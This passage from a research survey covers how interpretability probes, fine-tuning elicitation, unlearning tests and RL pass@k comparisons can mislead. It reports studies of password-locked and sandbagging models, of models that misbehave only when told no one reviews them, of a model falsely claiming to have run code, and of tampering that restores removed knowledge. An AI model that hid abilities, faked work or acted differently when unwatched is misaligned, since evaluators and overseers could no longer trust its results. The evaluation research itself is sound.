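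The encoder computes all the strengths in one quick step. Sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best strengths separately for each activation, which takes longer. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that, in a setting where the correct sparse strengths can in principle be recovered from the activations, no encoder of this form gets them right for every possible input.

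A case with three features in two dimensions shows why. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Suppose that strengths are never negative and that at most two features are active. Every point (x, y) then has exactly one correct set of strengths, and the strength of the first feature is

max(0, x + |y|/√3).

The encoder can only compute functions of the form max(0, px + qy + b). The first feature has strength 1 at both w₁ + w₂ = (½, √3/2) and w₁ + w₃ = (½, −√3/2). If the encoder outputs 1 at both points, it must also output 1 halfway between them, at (½, 0), because px + qy + b changes evenly along a straight line. But the correct strength there is ½. One extra layer solves the problem, since it can compute |y| as max(0, y) + max(0, −y).

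The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues shows that some error is unavoidable, but not that it is large. Earlier proofs that simple autoencoders can recover sparse strengths don't contradict the theorem, because they cover only particular distributions or starting points near the solution.

To measure the effect, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from known features, usually 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time. They compared the standard encoder with sparse coding, encoders with hidden layers, and a method that keeps an autoencoder's dictionary but searches for the strengths separately for each input. In some tests they supplied the true strengths or the true dictionary, which ruled out that part as the cause of a poor result.

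They report substantially more accurate strengths for little extra computation. When they trained encoders to predict known strengths, the ones with hidden layers overtook the standard encoder given enough computation. On activations from GPT-2, more powerful encoders also produced features easier to interpret.

An autoencoder may mark a feature as inactive only because its encoder failed to detect it. A good way to check is to keep the dictionary fixed and search for the feature strengths directly. Using a stronger encoder is less risky than using a stronger alignment map, because the strengths it produces still have to rebuild the activation through a linear decoder. But better strengths won't make a dictionary useful if the network doesn't use its directions.

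The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns depends on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. With 131,000 features on activations from Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The search may be too weak, so that each run finds only part of a larger set of real features, or too free, so that many different dictionaries describe the activations equally well and much of each one is arbitrary. A feature that appears with many seeds is less likely to be an accident of one run, but it could still reflect a regularity in the training text that the network does not use.

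### Controls for both errors

To interpret a fit, researchers need to estimate both f and r. They can estimate f by running the same search where the property is absent, and r by running it where the property is known to be present.

Tarasov and colleagues replaced the trained weights in SmolLM2-1.7B's transformer layers with random ones, but kept its trained embedding table and output layer. Their search still found vectors that stored 148 tokens on average, compared with 335 for the fully trained model. Much of the ability to recite text from a vector evidently does not require trained transformer layers. The exact ratio means little, though, because a better search reached far more than 335 tokens on the trained model. When only the output layer was random, the count fell to 33.

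A random network's activations still carry information about the input. A search on such a network can also fail for reasons unrelated to learned features. The adapters in the previous section, for example, stored little because the random model's output layer was too weak. A low score on random weights therefore does not by itself show that a high score on the trained network reflects something the network learned.

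Shuffling the labels at random removes the connection between the network's activations and the answers without changing the network. The search for a map needs the same budget and tuning as in the real experiment, or the control will underestimate how much the search can memorise. Arora and colleagues (2024) applied this idea, which comes from Hewitt and Liang, to causal abstraction. The control detects memorisation, but it doesn't detect a map that computes a real property the network ignores. For example, a map that computes who gave the mango would fail on random labels but still succeed on a network with random weights.

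**Held-out data.** It matters which data the researcher holds out. In the main experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, and the results did not separate the trained 410-million-parameter model from the version with random weights. When the researchers tested on new names, even the non-linear map failed on the random model, while on the trained model it still agreed perfectly and the linear map agreed fairly well. The paper's discussion presents this as a general failure of the map to carry over to new names, but the detailed results show it only for the random model.

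The text-storing vectors show a similar contrast between fitted and new texts. The shared W and b from the opening section stored an average of 742 tokens for each of the 50 texts used to fit them, but only 8.7 tokens of each new text. If they had been tested only on those 50 texts, they would have looked like a general property of the model.

**Planted structure.** Researchers can also train a network to work in a known way and check whether their method recovers it. Sutter and colleagues used a task based on three comparisons, A, B and C, which two algorithms solve with the same outputs but different intermediate results. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "A or C", then checks whether both that result and B are true. The team trained one network to hold the first algorithm's pair of intermediate results in its second layer,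 and another to hold the second algorithm's pair.

| Algorithm planted in the network | Map | Agreement with the planted algorithm | Agreement with the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | About 100% | About 75% |
| First | Non-linear | About 100% | Almost 100% |
| Second | Linear | About 100% | About 65% |
| Second | Non-linear | About 100% | About 100% |

The correct output changed in half of the tests, so a map that had no effect would have scored 50%. Both kinds of map recovered the planted algorithm, but only the linear one distinguished it from the alternative. With tests of the planted algorithm alone, the two kinds of map would have looked equally good.

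Planting structure in a network can make a method for finding it look better than it is. The training in this experiment put the intermediate results into chosen neurons, where even a method with no map could find them. A network that learns the task by itself may store them less conveniently, so a linear map that succeeds in this experiment might miss the same algorithm in that network.

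## Fine-tuning tests for hidden or removed abilities

Companies that test their models for dangerous abilities, like interpretability researchers, can miss an ability the model has or train one into it while testing it. A model may have an ability but fail when prompted, either because nobody has found the right prompt or because its training taught it not to use the ability. Evaluators therefore also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of the task. If the model then succeeds, it may have had the ability already or learned it from the examples.

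Elicitation means trying to bring out what a model can already do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods. Evaluators can prompt a "helpful-only" model, one that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, to test many abilities, or they can fine-tune a model on the task of interest.

The amount of fine-tuning helps distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. More training usually makes success more likely whether or not the model already had the ability. Four examples can hardly teach a model to program, so success after four is strong evidence that it already could. After millions of examples, a model may be almost certain to succeed even if it originally lacked the ability, so success is almost no evidence that it had it. Failure after four examples may only mean that four were too few to elicit the ability.

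### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model takes in from its training examples. For n examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the codelength of the correct answer to example i just before the model first trains on it, and L is the average codelength of answers to new examples after training.

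Suppose two models both start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2 bits after 100 examples. One drops to 0.2 bits after a single example, so its EDL is 2 + 99 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The other improves evenly over all 100 examples and averages 1.1 bits, so its EDL is 100 × 1.1 − 100 × 0.2 = 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed 50 times as much information from the examples.

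A single example can have a large effect if the model only has to learn which of its existing abilities to use. The prompt "What is 2 + 2?" could call for the answer "4" or the description "A simple addition problem", and one example shows which is wanted. Teaching a new ability usually takes more examples. If a task consists of 100 separate facts that come up at random, a learner needs about 519 examples on average to see each fact at least once. These are simplified models of learning, but the measurements in *Bits That Count* (2026) fit them. A few bits from one example were often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

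EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. If the learning rate is so low that the model improves only after many passes through the examples, the codelengths in the first pass stay high, and fine-tuning can appear to have taught an ability the model already had. The model may also be learning how to format its answers during the first examples, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that carry the answer.

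Another way to limit what fine-tuning can teach is to limit how many parameters it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These parameter counts are upper bounds on the minimum needed.

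The counting argument from the section on proofs shows why success after training so few parameters is good evidence that the model already had the ability. A hundred parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits, whereas the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions with four options each contain 2,000. If training those parameters made a model answer every question correctly, it must already have had some of the knowledge. The argument is weaker for abilities that follow from a short rule. The 57-parameter network described in the opening section can learn to add ten-digit numbers, so a hundred parameters could in principle hold a complete procedure for addition.

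### Models that work only with a password

To find out when fine-tuning misses an ability, researchers need models that are known to have that ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these locked models without using the password. Each model's score with the password showed how much performance there was to recover.

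On programming and mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, recovering it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution contains more information than the choice of an option and is harder to memorise.

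Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. It was not very effective when the demonstrations came from a subject the team had never locked.

When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference explanations left the locked models well below their score with the password, however many explanations the team used. Fine-tuning on explanations from the strong model they had learned to imitate brought them very close to that score. The reference explanations were probably too unlike anything the locked models could easily write.

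Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, had a similar effect. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. An evaluator who added more of the same demonstrations would have seen performance plateau and might have mistaken this for the limit of the model's ability. This is a serious problem for testing models that surpass the people or models available to demonstrate the task. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which worked only if the locked model already produced some good answers.

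### Four, eight and sixteen demonstrations

An average over several fine-tuning runs can hide runs that fail completely. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, used prompts that gave models an incentive to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They then fine-tuned the models on a few correct answers, with five runs for each number of demonstrations. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across the runs that trained all the parameters.

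| Model and test | Before | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24 | 68 ± 9 | 70 ± 2 | 68 ± 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27 | 64 ± 19 | 66 ± 13 | 74 ± 2 |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 18 | 77 ± 32 | 79 ± 25 | 92 ± 1 |

For Mistral-24B, the average hardly changed with more demonstrations. For Qwen3-32B it rose, probably because fewer runs failed rather than because the typical run improved. An average of 77 with a standard deviation of 32 would result from four runs at 91% and one at 19%, which is close to the score before fine-tuning. The MMLU figures for four demonstrations are similarly consistent with four runs at 72% and one at 29%. If so, four demonstrations were usually enough, and the main benefit of sixteen was that no run failed.

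The best run is therefore better evidence of what the model can do than the average, as long as the evaluator picks and scores it on different questions. An evaluator who did only one run with four demonstrations would have had perhaps a one in five chance of concluding that Qwen3-32B lacked the knowledge.

The number of demonstrations also affected which method scored higher. Niyigaba and colleagues propose training only a few parameters attached to selected attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. On MMLU with Qwen3-32B, this method averaged 70% with four demonstrations, compared with 64% for full fine-tuning. With sixteen demonstrations, full fine-tuning averaged 74% and their method 71%.

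The team also tested locked versions of a Mistral model from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025). Some had an ordinary password lock. Others had additional training, called circuit breaking, that made the model's internal activity differ when the password was missing. This was meant to make elicitation harder. Each kind of lock came in a base version and an instruct version, which had been trained to follow instructions.

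| Locked model | Five examples in the prompt | Start of the answer supplied | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, base | 58 | 57 | 28 |
| Password, instruct | 51 | 50 | 18 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 27 | 61 | 58 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28 | 25 | 29 |

Fine-tuning recovered much less from the password-locked models than five examples in the prompt did, although it is often described as the stronger test. It recovered more than the examples did from the circuit-broken base model. No method in this comparison worked well on all four models, so an evaluator needs to try several and keep the highest score. The best result on the circuit-broken instruct model was only 39%, from the team's own method. That model may have lost some of its knowledge during the extra training, or it may still have knowledge that none of the methods recovered.

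### Too little training and too much

Too large an optimisation budget can ruin the evidence from a test for a hidden behaviour, because any model will learn the behaviour if it gets enough training. The storage experiments did not have this problem, since a larger budget could only improve the evidence as long as the experimenter kept the best result.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for tendencies, meaning things a model can do but rarely does. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Five control models always behaved well. Ten prompting methods drew out the bad behaviour from both groups at indistinguishable rates.

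The team then fine-tuned all ten models on open examples of the bad behaviour for 100 steps, changing only a random share of the parameters. For most behaviours, the models with a hidden tendency adopted the behaviour much more readily than the controls when the team trained 3 to 10% of the parameters, which is where the difference was greatest. With too small a share, neither group learned anything, and with too large a share, both learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared.

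The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search over many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters, the model reached 64% of the full adapter's score for false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours.

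This comparison can mislead, because some behaviours may be harder to learn whether or not a model has a hidden tendency towards them. In the experiment with planted tendencies, all five models were slow to learn to leave tasks unfinished, even the one that already had this tendency. Comparing different models on the same behaviour avoids this problem. Gemma3-27b-it, which is known to express distress in long conversations, readily learned to do so with 15 to 25% of the adapter's parameters, while two models without this habit did not. But those models differ from Gemma in many other ways, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a tendency.

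### What a claim of removal covers

Developers sometimes want to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, and methods that attempt this are known as unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the model's weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been had the year been 1949. In symbols,

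I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and I the mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

If this condition holds, further training can recover the answer only if the training data supply it. Saying that the knowledge is gone is therefore a claim about every possible training run, but a test covers only the runs someone tried.

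Many tests count how many steps a model needs to relearn the deleted material. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would show that the knowledge was still there. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that do not help in guessing one another, such as the years of historical events. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. Because the training facts do not reveal the test answers, any knowledge of the test facts that comes back must have been in the weights.

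One study tested three unlearning methods. For knowledge from the models' original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because some correct answers come from guessing. If the original model scored 80% after fine-tuning on questions with four options, 88% of that would be a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original score. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about all the unlearning methods it covered, and found fine-tuning especially effective at restoring suppressed knowledge.

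A failure in Deeb and Roger's test would be harder to interpret, because if a model hid each fact separately, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. To check this, they taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information was certainly still there. They also trained the model to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them brought the others back to 83%. The test can therefore succeed even when a model hides particular facts rather than a whole subject, at least in this artificial case.

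### Resistance up to 10,000 steps

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge out of the model from the start, rather than delete it later. They filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. When they fine-tuned these models on biology papers of the kind they had filtered out, the models showed "substantial resistance" to this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

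This result comes from four fine-tuning runs per model, all with the same papers and learning rate. It is evidence that this kind and amount of training does not fully restore the missing knowledge. An attacker might still restore it within 10,000 steps by using better training examples or a different learning rate.

Enough training on a subject would presumably teach it to any model of this kind, so it is fairer to compare an unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. The filtered models come close to that, and so provide a version of the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing. If an unlearned model regains its knowledge in a few hundred steps, while a filtered model of the same size has not acquired it after 10,000, the unlearning probably left most of the knowledge in place.

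The result also depends on how O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge. They used harmless multiple-choice questions to stand in for dangerous knowledge, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test that does not show the options together. One form of tampering raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the added test. They suspect that this tampering made the models better at guessing.

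A model that lacks knowledge can still use information in its input. The filtered models did well when the input included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them resist this test too, but no model resisted fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Tests that used only fine-tuning would not have revealed this weakness.

Trying more training settings can matter as much as allowing more steps. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with publicly downloadable weights against nine kinds of tampering attack. They searched for good hyperparameters separately for each combination of model and attack, and most of the existing defences they tested failed. Deeb and Roger similarly found that an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths defeated a defence designed specifically to withstand fine-tuning. A figure such as 10,000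 steps is therefore much more convincing if it comes with such a search.

### Planted locks and natural ones

In many of these experiments, researchers hid the ability themselves by adding a lock, and abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. Researchers usually add the lock by fine-tuning a finished model, which may change the model only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the timing of the lock matters, using small models of 18 million parameters that learned to apply simple functions one after another. Models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, though still not much. In the larger experiments, the models had also been specially trained in the skill before the lock hid it, which may have made the skill easier to recover.

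Natural cases could also be easier to elicit than planted ones, because researchers design some planted locks, such as the circuit-broken ones, to withstand elicitation. Planted knowledge, too, can be harder to recover than natural knowledge. When Deeb and Roger taught models invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, not far above chance. The same methods had failed to remove knowledge from the models' original training. A developer who tested them only on planted facts would have greatly overestimated how well they work.

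The main argument for planted cases is that they can serve as positive controls, whereas researchers usually don't know what is hidden in an ordinary model. The natural cases studied so far, such as Qwen's false claims about running code and the historical dates that returned after unlearning, also support the idea that existing tendencies and knowledge take less training to bring out. However, researchers chose these cases because they already knew about the behaviour or knowledge, so the results don't show how often fine-tuning would find a hidden ability that nobody suspects.

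## Reinforcement learning runs and output limits

Reinforcement learning from checked answers trains a model on its own attempts, marked only as right or wrong, rather than on correct solutions written by someone else, as in fine-tuning on demonstrations. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Both sides rely on searches that limit the number of training steps, the number of attempts per problem and the length of each attempt.

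### How the training works

In GRPO, the most common method in the studies below, the model makes several attempts at a problem, often eight. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across all the attempts, usually divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so before that division the right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

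If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A run that visits this problem 20 times, with eight attempts each time, has only a 15% chance of producing a correct answer to reward. Unless practice on other problems helps, the model probably won't learn to solve this one during the run, even if it would have in a longer run.

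### Counting successes over many attempts

The standard measure in this dispute is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Experimenters don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and use the estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where the fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. With eight attempts, two of them correct, and k = 3, there are C(8, 3) = 56 selections, of which C(6, 3) = 20 contain no correct attempt. The estimate is 1 − 20/56, or 64%. Putting p = 2/8 into the first formula would give 58%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The published figures are averages over all the problems in a test.

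When k is large, a model can have a high pass@k even if it rarely succeeds. A model that gets one answer right in 256 attempts has an estimated pass@1 of 0.4% and a pass@256 of 100%. Training can therefore raise one measure and lower the other. For example, if a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before training, and afterwards solves the first 90% of the time and the second never, its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45% but its pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

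After n straight failures, the probability of success on each attempt, p, could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. The exact upper bound is 1.2% after 256 failures and 17% after 16.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. The team also did its own training run with a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while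 pass@256 kept falling.

The base models' success at large k could come from lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check, the team read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of the trained models "remain bounded by those of their base models". The base models' successes are feasibility results, and show that base models can solve many problems that seemed to require the training. These results do not establish a limit on the trained models, though. Yue and colleagues use the base model's pass@256 to estimate the most it could do, but successes in 256 attempts give only a lower bound on that. They also tested particular training runs, and leave open whether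 training on a larger scale would overtake the base model.

One comparison suggests that the training procedure, not the model's size, sets the limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by a much stronger model scored above its base model at every k. The same network could therefore have abilities that reinforcement learning had not produced.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue the opposite in *ProRL*. They report that much longer training produced gains even on tasks where the base model fails. They also used a wide mix of tasks and periodically reset the reference model, a copy that the trained model must stay close to. A success is solid evidence that the trained model can do a task, but the claim that the ability is new depends on the base model's failures, and so on how many attempts the base model was given.

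*KARL* (2026) makes a similar claim about agents that search for information, with much less evidence. Among the questions with the longest searches, the base model failed some in all 16 attempts, and more than 20% of these became at least partly solvable after training. But a model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it 16 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve many of these questions occasionally.

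No number of failures by the base model could prove that an ability is entirely new, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Estimating how many attempts the base model would need is more useful. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple steps that the model can already do. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 35% of the time, and whether that counts as a new ability or an improved old one depends largely on how "new ability" is defined.

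### What happens when training continues

Several studies from 2026 compare shorter and longer training, and their results differ. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

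The falling average combines changes in both directions. Early in training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. Some of these changes would occur without any training. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing all 256, and it would probably succeed at least once on a repeat of the test. A second set of 256 attempts by the unchanged base model would show how many of the changes are due to chance.

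Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence from an intervention in which they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, so even eight failures could push the model away from its usual mistakes. In ordinary training, most updates come from problems that the model already solves at least once in eight attempts, where pass@256 can rise almost no further. A fall in pass@256 is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning cannot teach anything new.

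In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) improved a model's accuracy by continuing to train it past an apparent plateau. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and scored its answers both with and without requiring the correct format. In a short run, the model mostly learned the format. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. After the results levelled off, the team trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, and accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

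The same team also examined another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When it gave only its single most probable answer, there were 29 GSM8K problems that it solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It could therefore already solve these problems, but we can't infer the same about the gains from the 2,000 extra steps, because they came from a different model.

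Rewards during training can also be too noisy to show whether a run has stopped improving. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the reward showed no upward trend over the last 150 of 1,000 steps, but pass@64 on one category of questions rose from 78% to 81%. Each batch contained only two problems, so noise in the reward could easily have hidden a slow improvement, but the three-point gain could also be noise.

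The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting point as well as the length of the run. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had not finished its original training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose. When the same model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

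### Which crossings are real

The crossing curves need a statistical test. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k use the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that one curve overtakes the other. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tests the difference between the two curves across the whole range of k at once, and accepts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models trained by reinforcement learning, including four that Yue and colleagues used, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing several models. The other curves may still cross, but the data were too weak to show it.

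Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem and a generous length limit. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models did fall behind their base model, including the one released with *ProRL*, which fell behind somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. The *ProRL* model's result is evidence against a general expansion of what it can solve in competition mathematics, but not against gains on particular problems or other kinds of task.

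The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the *ProRL* model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. Most of the hard problems became easier, and the losses at large k came from 2 to 3% of the problems, on which the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. Yang also gave the trained models the beginning of a correct solution by the base model, up to 4,096 tokens long. They still failed to solve most of these problems, which is better evidence of a real loss than another hundred failed attempts would be.

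Yang's largest test used 4,096 attempts on each of 3,000 problems. Four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with GRPO fell behind the base model in problems solved at about 200 attempts per problem and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions solved more than the base model at every number of attempts. The GRPO versions' disadvantage at high numbers of attempts is well established for these runs, though a different training recipe or starting model could give another result.

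### A 14-billion-parameter model and repository bugs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, attributes a failed run to the model's size. The task came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. A 14-billion-parameter model had to find and fix each bug by issuing commands, and the project's own tests checked whether the fix worked. About 280 bugs were available for training.

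The first run collapsed within 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma then tried five more versions with different settings. The last was stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but the average reward had fallen from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Verma calls this a "capacity mismatch" and argues that fixing such bugs takes a long chain of correct steps, which a model of this size cannot complete reliably, and that reinforcement learning cannot raise this limit.

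The experiments rule out two other explanations. The last run did not collapse, so instability alone cannot account for the lack of progress. It also used partial rewards for intermediate activity, so the model did get a training signal. However, Verma's own list of causes includes several that no run excluded:

- The partial rewards favoured activity, such as running commands and producing edits, over repairing the bug.
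- There were only about 280 bugs to learn from.
- The reward came at the end of about ten rounds of commands, with nothing to show which of them had helped.

The run may also have been too short. During the training of *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model first got worse at mathematics and took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. Someone who had stopped that run at step 146 would have seen only the decline. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a plateau after several hundred steps and gives two possible reasons, a limit of the model and too little training. A plateau alone can't distinguish between them.

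The claim that reinforcement learning cannot raise the ceiling rests largely on a separate test with 30 mathematics problems. In 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 and a version trained for 200 steps solved 19. The trained version solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. The difference of one problem means very little, because a problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts on average has a 47% chance of being solved at least once in 64. Even if the ten unsolved problems were a random sample, the result would be compatible with training making up to 26% of such problems solvable. Verma cancelled a longer run on the basis of this test, which may have been a sensible way to save money. But the longer run could have shown whether more training helps, and Verma acknowledges that the *ProRL* recipe remains untested.

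Verma also states the conclusion more narrowly, as a failure of this model with this reward, this set-up and about 280 bugs, and the evidence supports that version. Verma recommends training a student of the same size with token-by-token guidance from a stronger model, starting with easier coding tasks, which assumes that capacity is not the main obstacle. If a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way could fix new repository bugs, the capacity explanation would be wrong. Verma tried the method only on GSM8K, where the model had almost no room to improve.

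### Answers cut off by a token limit

A limit on the length of each answer can distort results even without any training. Reasoning models write out their working before the final answer, so a model that reaches the limit before answering usually scores zero, however good its working was.

In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on GSM8K with output limits of 192 and 768 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

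| Model | 192 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, base | 19.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 14.0 | 14.5 |

Fine-tuning seemed to improve the 9B model's score by 13 points under the short output limit, but lowered it by 9.5 points under the longer one. The fine-tuned models had learned to answer briefly, so the longer limit made almost no difference to their scores. On the 4B model, fine-tuning lowered the score by about 58 points at the longer limit.

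The fine-tuned models may only have learned to answer without writing out their working, so these losses don't show that the models can no longer reason. The 768-token limit may also still be too short for the 9B base model, since a model with more than twice as many parameters is unlikely to really be so much worse than the 4B model at school mathematics.

Counting the responses that hit the output limit makes such results much easier to interpret. Let A be the measured accuracy and u the share of responses cut off before the model gave a final answer. If the limit cuts off the text without changing how the model writes, the accuracy without a limit lies between A and A + u. Few experiments give an upper bound with so little extra work, but this bound applies only to the model's ordinary behaviour with that prompt.

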